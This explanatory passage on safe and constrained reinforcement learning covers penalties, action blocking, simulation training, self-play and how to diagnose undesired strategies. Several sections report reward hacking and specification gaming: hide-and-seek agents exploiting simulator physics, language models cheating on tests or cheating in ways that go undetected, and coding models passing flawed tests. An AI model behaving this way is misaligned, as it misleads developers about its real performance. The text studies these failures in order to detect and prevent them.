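*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) showed how sensitive training can be to the size of a fixed penalty. A simulated four-legged robot earned points for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, it pursued the reward and constantly left the zone. With a weight of 5, it stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward.

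Achiam and colleagues proposed a method that recalculates the penalty at every update by predicting how the update will change the number of violations. In their tests, it kept violations close to the limit. Adjusting λ gradually usually brought violations to the limit eventually, but λ could lag behind changes in the agent's behaviour. The four-legged robot, for example, stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run. Violations then rose faster than the penalty. Starting with a penalty of 1,000 prevented violations in simpler tasks but could greatly reduce the return.

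A larger comparison two years later reversed the ranking. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei trained simulated robots on 18 tasks, with obstacles placed differently in each episode. The table gives the scores of two methods as percentages of those of a standard algorithm trained without a limit.

| Method | Return | Violations above the limit | Violations over all of training |
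|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradually adjusted penalty | 24% | 3% | 25% |
| Penalty calculated afresh at each update | 78% | 59% | 65% |

With the gradually adjusted penalty, the robots nearly met the limit but lost about three quarters of their return. Some loss was unavoidable, since the unrestricted robots earned part of their return by driving through hazards. The experiment did not include fixed penalties, so it cannot show whether a well-chosen one would have done as well.

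Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, compared the two approaches, though on a classification task without reinforcement learning. The classifier had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70 per cent. The researchers tried 20 numbers as fixed penalties and the same 20 as values of η. None of the fixed penalties brought the average to within one percentage point of 70, while 15 of the values of η did. The classifier with an adjustable penalty was 84 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed penalty, but each attempt requires a full training run.

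They also argue that limits make a team easier to hold accountable than penalties do. An outsider can check whether an agent stays within a limit of 2 collisions per 100 trips, and anyone can see when the team raises the limit to 4. Lowering a penalty from 90 points to 70 may allow just as many additional collisions, but it looks like routine tuning.

A suitable fixed penalty can be hard to find. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight penalties from 0.3 to 1,000 for each task. In one of the navigation tasks, none kept enough of the return to meet the researchers' rule for choosing a penalty.

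An adjustable penalty does not always work better than a fixed one. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) compared the two on two problems outside reinforcement learning and found that the fixed penalty did as well or better. Early measurements of the violations were noisy, and the adjustable penalty reacted to the noise. In reinforcement learning, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues note in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that results depend heavily on λ and that there is little evidence on how reliable automatic adjustment is.

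The team also still has to choose the starting penalty and η. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to another software library, warns that a large value for either can lead to low reward, while small values can lead to violations.

### Penalties that overshoot

The delivery robot's penalty swings because λ adds up past violations. After two bad rounds the penalty stays high for a while, even though the robot has already changed its route. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduces such swings with a method from control engineering. Its penalty also depends on the current number of violations and on how fast that number is changing, so it can rise before the total has built up and fall as soon as the agent improves.

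Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that both the original method and the one from 2020 still swing and often exceed the limit. Their own controller reduced violations by up to 74 per cent. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cause of these swings besides noise. If a program solves for the best λ while holding the policy fixed, λ jumps between zero and its highest permitted value as the agent crosses the limit, even when the count of violations is exact.

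If the penalty never stops rising, the agent may be unable to meet the limit. Ramirez and colleagues recommend watching for this. A team can then check whether the task is possible within the limit before training further.

### What a limit leaves unprotected

A constraint does not make the agent safe while it is learning. The delivery robot had 20 collisions before its penalty passed 80 points, and the penalty would not have risen that far without them. Achiam and colleagues state that the gradual method is guaranteed to meet the limit only once training has settled. In the 18 robot tasks, agents trained with this method still committed a quarter as many violations during training as agents trained with no limit. That is acceptable in a simulator but may not be around people.

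A limit on the average can also hide very bad episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) measured violations while a simulated car learned to reach a goal. With the adjustable penalty from control engineering, the car averaged 13.7 violations per episode, but the worst tenth of episodes had at least 48 and the worst hundredth at least 83. Without a limit, the average was higher, at 19.9, but the worst hundredth had at least 68. A method designed to keep every episode within its limit reduced the average to 0.2, with only slightly less reward.

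A constraint also doesn't protect against badly measured violations. If only a touch sensor on the cup robot's gripper counts collisions, the robot can meet any limit while hitting furniture with its elbow. Similarly, a language model penalised for detected cheating can avoid the penalty by cheating in ways that go undetected. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints merely replace the problem of designing a reward with that of designing a count of violations. They reply that people can help train the count, as they can a reward model, and that a rule such as not hitting people applies to many tasks, whereas a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another. Being reusable makes a good count more valuable, but the team still has to check that it records the right events.

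Even an accurate count of violations covers only the situations in training. A robot that stays within its limit in 100 simulated kitchens may exceed it in a new one, so the team has to count violations again in situations the agent has not practised in.

### Making the action impossible

Sometimes a team can block an unacceptable action outright. For a robot arm in a factory, OpenAI suggests a barrier around the arm or a switch that shuts it down when someone comes too close. In software, a program can check each command before it runs and block any that would delete a database.

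A program can also remove the action from the agent's choices. The cup robot described earlier had a 50 per cent chance of passing a chair on the left, a 30 per cent chance of passing it on the right and a 20 per cent chance of stopping. If there is a child on the left, the program sets the probability of passing there to zero and rescales the other two to 60 and 40 per cent. For a continuous action, such as setting a motor's speed, the program can cap the value.

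Blocking works from the first episode, however badly the agent behaves, and needs no penalty or examples of violations. Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing a requirement directly wherever the problem's structure allows, because the requirement then holds throughout training. Blocking also removes one cause of the inaction trap, since the agent loses no points for attempting a blocked action, but the agent still needs a reward for doing the task.

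The team has to know in advance which actions to block and in which situations. That is easy for a command that deletes a database. It is harder for a collision, which results from many movements that may each be harmless elsewhere, so blocking it requires reliably predicting where the robot and everyone around it will be. A list of blocked commands can also miss other ways to do the same damage, such as emptying a file instead of deleting it.

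If the program blocks an action during training, the agent may never learn to avoid it, because it never experiences the consequences. The agent's policy may still give the action a high probability before the program removes it. The team therefore has to keep the block in place when it deploys the agent, or retrain and retest the agent without it.

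## Running the training in simulation

Most agents practise in a simulator, a program that calculates what would happen after each action. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018) points out that long trial and error can damage a real robot. The team taught a real four-legged robot to walk, but needed an algorithm designed to learn from a modest number of trials.

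### One round of training

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal, to walk over slopes, stairs and obstacles. The training took under 20 minutes on a single graphics chip. One round goes as follows:

1. The simulator runs 4,096 copies of the robot side by side, all with the same policy. In each copy, the policy receives an observation and chooses a target position for every joint. The simulator then calculates the movement over the next fiftieth of a second. Each copy takes 24 such steps.
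2. The program records the observation, action and reward at every step, the probability that the policy gave to the action, and whether the robot fell. This produces 4,096 × 24 = 98,304 recorded steps.
3. A second network predicts the value of each situation. The program compares these predictions with the rewards that followed and calculates an advantage for every action.
4. The algorithm adjusts both networks. It divides the recorded steps into four parts and goes through them all five times, making 20 small adjustments.
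5. The program discards the recorded steps and begins the next round with the new policy. Robots that fell return to a starting position, and the others carry on from where they were.

Rudin and colleagues ran 1,500 of these rounds.

An episode can last 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, so it can span about 42 rounds. The algorithm therefore changes the policy long before an episode ends, using the predicted value of the latest situation in place of the rewards still to come.

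The program needs the same prediction when an episode reaches its time limit. The limit exists only to give the robots fresh starting positions, and the robots cannot observe the time. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step with a discount factor of 0.99, so continuing to walk is worth about 100 points. If the program treated the time limit as a real ending, it would value the last step at only 1 point, as if the robot had fallen. Adding the predicted value at the time limit raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

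The program discards the data because a policy-gradient update needs actions chosen by something close to the current policy. Q-learning can store old steps and reuse them, since its update does not depend on which policy chose the action. Berner, Brockman and colleagues measured how old data affects a policy-gradient method in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). When their machines played whole games before sending in the results, the data was hours old and the updates were often useless or harmful. Even a delay of a few minutes slowed learning noticeably. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. Rudin and colleagues used theirs five times and still trained quickly, so the acceptable amount of reuse probably depends on the task.

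### How a day of computing becomes years of practice

The table works out how much experience the walking robots gathered.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in one round | 4,096 × 24 | 98,304 |
| Steps in the whole run | 98,304 × 1,500 | 147,456,000 |
| Experience at 50 steps per second | 147,456,000 ÷ 50 | 2,949,120 seconds, or 34 days |
| Experience from a day of computing | 34.1 days × 72 runs of 20 minutes | 2,458 days, or 6.7 years |

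Each copy gathered 12 minutes of experience in a run of nearly 20 minutes, which is slower than a real robot could have learned. The speed came entirely from the number of copies. If every copy ran in real time, 4,096 of them would gather 11.2 years of experience per day. Driving simulators such as Gigaflow use the same method for cars.

Adding more simulated robots helps only up to a point. If the amount of data per round is fixed, more robots means fewer steps for each. Rudin and colleagues found that learning suffered when each robot took fewer than about 25 steps in a row, or half a second of movement, because that was too short to show enough of an action's consequences. With very few robots, much of the data came from nearly identical moments in the same walk. The best compromise was 2,048 to 4,096 robots.

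### Why so many attempts are necessary

An untrained agent rarely succeeds. If random movements bring the cup to the sink once in 10,000 episodes, the robot needs about a million episodes to collect 100 successes.

Chance also hides small differences between actions. Suppose one grip succeeds in 50 per cent of attempts and another in 52 per cent. A program needs about 5,000 attempts with each grip before the difference is twice as large as the typical error in measuring it. A task contains many such choices, and each changes the results of the others.

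Clipping limits each update, so a rare action can take dozens of rounds to become the robot's usual choice. Many skills also depend on earlier ones. After 500 rounds, Rudin and colleagues' robots could cross slopes and walk down stairs. Climbing stairs took longer, but by 1,000 rounds the robots had reached the hardest level of every kind of terrain.

### Varied starts and gradually harder tasks

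If every episode starts in the same kitchen with the cup in the same place, the robot can learn one fixed series of movements and fail when someone moves the cup. Teams therefore vary the starting situation. This also lets agents experience rare events. The video game Dota 2 contains a powerful monster called Roshan. Early in training, OpenAI's agents always lost to it, and they would have learned to avoid it permanently. Berner and colleagues gave Roshan a random amount of health in each game, so that even weak agents sometimes won and learned the value of beating it.

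A curriculum is a series of tasks that become harder as the agent improves. Rudin and colleagues gave each robot a type of terrain and a level of difficulty. Stairs, for example, started with steps 5 centimetres high and ended with steps of 20. A robot moved up a level if it walked off the edge of its 8-metre square, and down if it covered less than half the distance required by its commanded speed. Robots that completed the top level restarted at a random level, which kept them from forgetting the easier terrain.

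A program can also learn to design the tasks, but then its reward needs the same scrutiny as the agent's. Dharna and colleagues describe PAIRED, a method in which one program creates tasks for two agents. The program earns points when the first agent does much better than the second, which should lead to tasks that are difficult but possible. When researchers tried this on a simulated robot whose joints the program could make stiffer during an episode, the program appeared to tell the two agents apart. It made the task easy for the first and applied stronger forces to the second. This widened the gap in their scores, and the training failed.

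### Learning from copies of itself

In a game with opponents, self-play provides a curriculum without anyone designing one. The agent plays against copies of itself, so its opponents are always about as good as it is. Early in training, simple tactics can win. Once a tactic works, the copies use it too, and the agent has to learn to counter it.

An agent that plays only against its latest copy can cycle through strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it may switch from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. In more complex games, an agent can also forget how to beat strategies that its latest copy no longer uses. Berner and colleagues therefore had their agent play 80 per cent of its games against the latest version and 20 per cent against older ones. Each time the agent beat an older version, the program chose that version less often, which left more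 games for versions that could still win.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues used self-play to find out how much agents could learn from a very simple reward. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

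An episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody earned points. On each later step, every hider received +1 if the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Any agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square received −10. Agents received no points for touching a box or ramp.

The agents went through six stages. Baker and colleagues give the number of episodes for the first five, and Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives it for the sixth.

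| Episodes so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Early training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide inside |
| 100 million | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
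| 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter |

In a separate measurement of training speed, the agents took 132 million episodes and 34 hours to learn to lock away the ramps. The researchers had expected this to be the last stage because the seekers seemed to have no tools left.

The fifth strategy, which the researchers called box surfing, depended on a peculiarity of the simulator. An agent moved by applying a force to itself, whether or not it was touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and grabbed it could move the box too. A person standing on a crate cannot drag it across the floor this way. The seekers were rewarded for box surfing because it helped them find the hiders, but a robot could not use the trick.

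OpenAI warns that agents often exploit an environment or its physics in ways its builders did not intend. Packt Hub lists three more cases from this project. Before there was a penalty for leaving the arena, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Hiders also used faults in how the simulator handled contact between objects to remove ramps from the arena. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

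The variety of arenas strongly affected how many stages the agents reached. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had one member and the number and shape of the boxes never changed. Without walls, larger teams reached four stages and single players only two. Some of those hiders ran about holding boxes in front of them as shields.

*AgentGarten* (2026) returns to the game with agents built on models that have already learned about objects and tools from internet data. One hider and one seeker take turns, control their movements by writing short programs, and save useful skills in files for later rounds. The hiders built a shelter by round 4 and the seekers used a ramp by round 10. The 2019 agents took longer, largely because they began with random networks and had to learn how objects move.

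### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system that Berner and colleagues trained, shows how much experience self-play can require in a complicated game. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which the system makes about 20,000 decisions. According to OpenAI, the system played the equivalent of 45,000 years over 180 days of training, spread across ten months, or an average of 250 years per day. Each game ran at about half speed, so that rate would have required about 180,000 games running at once. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions two games to none. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public, although that figure includes games that its opponents abandoned.

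The team chose the rewards by hand at the start of the project, using its knowledge of the game, and later made only small changes. The table lists some of the rewards.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | +6 |
| Gaining 100 gold | +0.6 |
| Losing one's own character | −1 |
| Killing an enemy character | −0.6 |

Killing an enemy carries a penalty of −0.6, but a kill also brings gold and experience, which earn enough points to keep the total from being negative.

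Every reward except the one for winning shrinks by 40 per cent for each ten minutes of play, because players grow stronger and late events would otherwise dominate training. A win is always worth 5 points, while the reward for a barracks falls from 6 points at the start of the game to 6 × 0.6⁴ = 0.78 points after 40 minutes.

Each character also shared its rewards with its teammates, and the shared fraction grew during training. When the fraction was 0.3, a character that earned 1 point alone kept 0.7 and received a fifth of the remaining 0.3, for a total of 0.76. Each of the other four received 0.06. When the fraction was 1, all five received 0.2. Low sharing early in training made it clearer whose action had earned the points, and full sharing later favoured actions that helped the team.

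These rewards sped up learning, but a smaller experiment suggests that agents can learn the game without them. An agent rewarded only for winning learned much more slowly but eventually beat a hand-written program consistently. It played the opening worse than agents trained with the full set of rewards.

### From the simulator to a real robot

A simulator is never an exact copy of the world. Its floor may be less slippery than the real one, its robot a kilogram lighter, and its motors may respond immediately when real ones take time. At 50 decisions per second, a delay of 20 milliseconds means each command takes effect one step late. A policy trained without this delay may correct a stumble too late, then correct it again when it no longer needs to.

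One remedy is to vary these properties during training, a method called domain randomisation. The program gives each copy of the robot its own friction, mass and motor delay, drawn from ranges that should include the real values. A policy that depends on one exact value makes many of the copies fall, so it gets a low average return. Training favours a policy that works across the ranges, though it may produce a more cautious walk than one fitted to a single robot.

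Rudin and colleagues varied the ground friction from 0.5 to 1.25. They also pushed each robot every ten seconds, changing its speed by up to 1 metre per second in each direction, and added errors to its observations, such as errors of up to 10 centimetres in terrain height. The motors were too complicated to describe with simple equations, so the simulator used a neural network to calculate their forces.

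The reward had nine parts. The robot could earn up to 1 point per second for moving at the commanded speed and up to 0.5 for turning at the commanded rate. If its speed was off by 0.5 metres per second, the first reward fell to 0.37. The robot lost 1 point per second if it bobbed up or down at 0.5 metres per second, enough to cancel the full reward for speed. Smaller penalties discouraged jerky movements, high motor forces and knocks to the legs, and a bonus encouraged longer steps.

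In simulation, the robot climbed stairs with 20-centimetre steps almost every time. The real robot also walked up and down stairs and over obstacles with no further training, but it was less reliable because its laser-scanned map of the ground contained many errors, especially at high speed. Rudin and colleagues therefore limited it to 0.6 metres per second. The random errors in training had not fully prepared the policy for such a poor map, and randomisation protects only against differences that the team thought to include.

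The same set-up worked for other simulated robots after retraining, including an ANYmal carrying an arm that added about 20 per cent to its weight. A two-legged robot needed an extra reward for standing on one foot to learn to walk. The company Figure also trained its humanoid with parallel simulation.

### What to record

The return is the first thing to log, but it can stay flat or fall while the agent improves. In Rudin and colleagues' simulation, robots that improved moved to harder terrain, where they earned less reward. The researchers had to turn off this curriculum to compare training settings fairly. OpenAI Five's training program subtracted the opponents' average reward from each character's own, so an agent playing an equal opponent averaged zero whatever its skill.

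Logging each part of the reward separately shows where a change in the total came from. Suppose a walking robot's return rises from 10 to 12. If its points for speed fell from 15 to 14 while its penalties for effort fell from 5 to 2, the robot has learned to save energy by walking less well.

A team also needs a measure of success that plays no part in the reward. Berner and colleagues tested each new version of their agent against a fixed set of 83 opponents and calculated a skill rating. A random player scored 0 and the version that beat the world champions scored 254. They also discovered by accident that setting 128 of the network's numbers to zero made the agent win about 55 per cent of its games against the unchanged version. The agent's shaped reward stayed about the same, which would explain why training had not found the improvement.

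Videos can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. Rudin and colleagues found that their robots always learned to trot, but some dragged a leg or held their bodies too high or too low, so they adjusted the reward until the gait was good enough for the real machine. Baker and colleagues logged how far the agents moved boxes and ramps, which helped them see when a new strategy appeared. But they could not tell from distance alone whether a hider was building a shelter or pushing a box around aimlessly.

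Finally, the team should repeat the training with several random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Baker and colleagues used three seeds for hide-and-seek, and Rudin and colleagues averaged five runs when they compared numbers of robots. Four small Dota 2 runs with identical settings differed by about 2 rating points, which means the higher-rated player would win roughly 58 per cent of games. If a new reward improves a single run by that much, the improvement may be due to chance.

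## Finding out why an undesired strategy has appeared

Suppose the cup robot leaves the cup on the worktop under the window instead of putting it in the sink. A recording shows what the robot did but not why. There are four common causes:

- Too little learning. The robot would score more by using the sink, but it has not yet learned to do so reliably.
- A reward that favours the behaviour. Under the rewards as written, the worktop scores more than the sink.
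- A fault in the simulator. The simulated sensor over the sink also registers cups on the worktop, which a real sensor would not do.
- A different goal that fits the training situations equally well. In every training kitchen the sink was under the window, so the robot learned to carry cups to the window. In this kitchen the sink is somewhere else.

The team needs to know the cause before it changes anything. More training may correct the behaviour if the robot has learned too little, but will strengthen it if the reward favours it. Most of the tests below compare the unwanted behaviour's return with that of the intended behaviour.

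### The wolf that ran into a rock

In a simple computer game, a wolf had to catch sheep. It earned 10 points for a catch, lost 1 point for running into a rock and lost 0.1 points for every second that passed. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that after 20,000 rounds of training the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep. It had learned to kill itself by running into a rock, which lost it fewer points than an unsuccessful chase.

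The story went viral in China, and some readers blamed the rewards. Sdust, one of the game's designers, said the main problem was too little training. When the team trained the wolf for longer, it learned to catch the sheep.

The arithmetic supports Sdust. Suppose a chase lasts 30 seconds whether or not it succeeds, and later points count in full. The chase costs 3 points in time, so with a chance p of a catch its average return is 10p − 3. An immediate crash has a return of −1. Chasing is better when

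10p − 3 > −1, or p > 0.2

| Chance of a catch | Average return of a 30-second chase | Return of an immediate crash |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.5 | −1 |
| 20% | −1 | −1 |
| 50% | +2 | −1 |
| 90% | +6 | −1 |

Crashing was the better choice for a beginner, but a wolf that caught a sheep in more than 20 per cent of its chases would score higher by hunting. This threshold rises with the length of the chase, reaching 50 per cent at 60 seconds. Skilled hunting earned a higher score than crashing, so the wolf's problem was a lack of skill, although the small penalty for crashing made that skill harder to learn. ChinAI gives no catch rates, so readers cannot tell how close the wolf was to the threshold when the first training ended.

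To test whether the cause is too little learning, a team can train for longer or make the task easier, for example by slowing the sheep down, and see whether the behaviour disappears. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tried easier tasks with two small language models that had learned to cheat, then to solve problems properly, and then to cheat again. With easier problems, one model kept solving them properly, but the other still went back to cheating and also solved fewer of them. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could count in each update, both models returned to cheating sooner.

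Making a task easier can stop a behaviour that the scoring still rewards. The models cheated partly because they got too little reward for honest work, but sound scoring would have given them none for cheating.

### Two reasons for diving into a pit

Longer training is not a reliable test by itself, because an agent that has settled on a poor strategy may stop gathering the experience that would change it. Jueng demonstrated this on the five-by-five grid described earlier by giving the agent points for falling into a pit instead of taking them away. The agent learned to go to a pit in all ten runs, whether the pit reward was +5 or +20.

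The nearest pit is four moves from the start and the goal is eight. The first three moves can be the same on both routes, so the choice comes down to the fourth. From that square the goal is five moves away, and going there is worth

−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) + 10 × 0.95⁴ = −0.371 + 8.145 = 7.774

Entering the pit gives the pit reward at once and ends the episode, so it is the better choice only if that reward is above 7.774. Jueng found the same threshold by numerical search.

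| Pit reward | Value of the pit route from the start | Value of the goal route from the start | Best policy | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Go to the goal | Go to a pit |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Go to a pit | Go to a pit |

With +20, the agent found the best policy for a badly chosen reward, but with +5 it failed to find the best policy. The pit was closer and ended the episode, so the agent hardly ever reached the goal, and the goal's value could not spread back toward the start. Every training episode ended in a pit. Jueng at first mistook this failure for reward hacking and corrected the diagnosis only after calculating the best policy.

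The calculation has to use the discount factor from training. With γ = 0.5, the five moves to the goal would be worth only 0.44, and a pit reward of +5 would make the pit the best choice.

Jueng could calculate the best policy because the grid has only 25 squares and every move has a known result. The method, value iteration, repeatedly applies the Q-learning rule to every square, without an agent, until the values stop changing. A team can't do this for a walking robot or a language model, but it can score an example of the intended behaviour, such as a recorded human attempt or a simple hand-written program, with the same rewards and discount factor.

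If an example of the desired behaviour has a higher return than the trained agent, the agent has not learned enough. If it has a lower return, the reward or the simulator probably favours the unwanted behaviour. In CoastRunners, the circling boat outscored human players, so more training would not have made it race. A low-scoring example is weaker evidence than a high-scoring one, because it may be a clumsy attempt at the desired behaviour.

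### Rewards that fail as agents improve

A flawed reward can produce good behaviour for a long time. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic study of the problem. It used four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetes patient and flying a plane in the video game Riverraid. For each task, the researchers wrote a true reward, representing what the designers wanted, and one or more flawed versions (nine in all). They trained agents on the flawed versions and used the true reward only to judge the results.

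The flaws were of three types, which the traffic task illustrates:

| Type of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong weights | The reward includes the right things but penalises acceleration too little |
| Wrong measure | The reward uses average speed in place of average journey time |
| Too narrow a view | The reward measures speed only near the place where cars merge |

Pan and colleagues then made the agents more capable, mainly by using larger neural networks. For five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five cases it fell suddenly, because the larger networks had switched to a different strategy.

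The clearest case was a motorway where cars had to merge from a slip road. The agent controlled some of the cars and earned points for the average speed of all traffic. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

To see why this strategy scored well, suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is on the slip road, with 1 kilometre to go.

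| | The car merges | The car stops for 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 cars | 22 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the other car | 22 m/s | 0 |
| Average speed | 22 m/s | 23.8 m/s |
| Average time | 45 seconds | at least 52 seconds |

Stopping raises the average speed but also makes the average journey take longer. The two measures would have seemed interchangeable before any network found this strategy.

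In the pandemic task, the flawed reward left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed strict rules earlier, before hospitals showed signs of trouble, which kept both illness and the average level of restriction low but would have been unpopular. In the insulin task, the reward measured the patient's health risk but not the cost of treatment, and larger networks chose safer treatment that cost more. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the patient, and Pan and colleagues had in mind one who could not easily pay.

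Checking whether such rewards rise and fall with the true reward may not reveal their flaws. Pan and colleagues found that the two were strongly correlated in most cases, even where training had reduced the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) returned to the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks and found that every flawed reward it tested was correlated with the true one under a sensible starting policy. The correlation is measured on behaviour the team has already seen, so it may not hold for the new behaviour that training finds.

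Pan and colleagues also tested automatic alarms, which compared a new policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had approved. Each alarm did little better than guessing on at least one task.

### Later tests of the pattern

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in many small artificial environments with randomly generated pairs of rewards. They trained on one reward with increasing intensity and measured the other. The second reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments.

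The best policy can change suddenly even when the reward changes gradually. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, and its return is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the corresponding reward. The possible sets of frequencies form a solid with flat faces and corners, and for any reward at least one corner has the highest return. A small change in the reward usually leaves the same corner best, but past a certain point a different corner becomes best, and the best policy changes with it.

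Recent work with language models has found the same curve. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions, rewarded it for meeting a list of criteria, and measured true quality with a separate test. Both scores rose until about step 240. The separate test score then fell from its peak of 31.2 per cent, while the training score climbed to 72 per cent. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) found a steeper fall in a model that wrote programs. Its score on the flawed tests used in training reached 0.86, while its score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then dropped to 0.12.

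Verma describes how a team traced a fall in a model's accuracy to its cause. The model searched for information and earned separate points for searching often, citing sources and using the right format. Its reward stayed at about 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The limit on answer length might have been too tight, so the team doubled it. Accuracy collapsed again, which ruled out the length limit and suggested that the reward was the cause.

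More capable models do not always engage in more reward hacking. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, or refuse if answering would be unsafe, using a reward that strongly favoured refusing. Reward hacking fell from 42.6 per cent of answers in a model with 2 billion parameters to 18.3 per cent in one with 32 billion. Even so, more than half of the larger model's answers were worse than those it gave before this training. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models also had a smaller gap between their results on visible and hidden tests, though the gap never closed.

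The difficulty of the exploit may explain the difference. Only the larger networks in Pan and colleagues' study learned to block the slip road to earn more reward. Any model can refuse to answer, however, and a more capable one has a better chance of earning points by doing the task as intended. A team therefore cannot assume that a larger agent will be safer or more dangerous under the same reward, and has to test it again.

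Yao and colleagues also propose a way to check whether training created a failure or the model already had it. They compare each answer with the model's answer to the same question before reinforcement learning, and select those that earned a higher reward than before. If 40 per cent of all answers are reward hacking but 60 per cent of the answers with increased reward are, the gains are concentrated in the failures, which suggests that training is producing them. Another AI model judged the answers in this study, so its errors affect the percentages.

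Pan and colleagues cautioned that sudden changes come with little warning. *SimHack* (2026) tries to provide that warning by simulating when detectable reward hacking will start, using what it has learned from earlier runs. Its forecasts reflected changes in model size, learning rate and the number of attempts per question. The paper recommends using the simulation to compare the risk of different training plans, not as an exact substitute for a real run.

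### When two rewards can disagree

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise definition of a safe substitute for the true reward. Two rewards are hackable if switching from one policy to another can increase the average return under one reward while reducing it under the other. If no switch can do this, the rewards are unhackable, though a switch may still increase the return under one and leave the other unchanged.

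Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each cleaned room is worth 1 point to the owner. The robot's policy is a choice of which rooms to clean.

| Points in training for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | No | No choice of rooms scores higher in training and is worth less to the owner |
| 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone scores 1 and the other two rooms score 0, but the owner values them at 1 and 2 |

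Here the rewards can safely leave out one room but not two. However, the first row is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. If the robot can also decide at random, the rewards become hackable. For example, policy A cleans the attic half of the time and nothing else, so it averages 0.5 points in training and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40 per cent of the time, so it averages 0.4 points in training but is worth 1.4 to the owner. Training therefore favours A, although B is worth more to the owner.

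Skalse and colleagues prove that if agents may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. This remains true when only nearly optimal policies are compared. For a finite list of policies, they prove that a safe and useful substitute reward always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later found that the proof for the finite case needs one more condition, which excludes a rare special case.

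The theorem shows that almost any simplified reward could rank some pair of policies wrongly, but not that training will ever reach those policies or that the loss would be large. The definition also counts harmless disagreements. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score low on the training reward and very high on the true one, which makes the two rewards hackable, but no robot will come across that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Four of the nine flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues studied did not reduce the true reward.

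To blame the reward for an undesired strategy, the team has to show that the strategy earns more than the intended behaviour. Finding a flaw in the reward is not enough, because nearly every reward has one.

### Faults in the simulator

An undesired strategy may come from a fault in the simulator even when the reward is sound. In the game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Most agents did this by flying well, but some found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game's clock kept running. The plane met no enemies, so it survived without firing.

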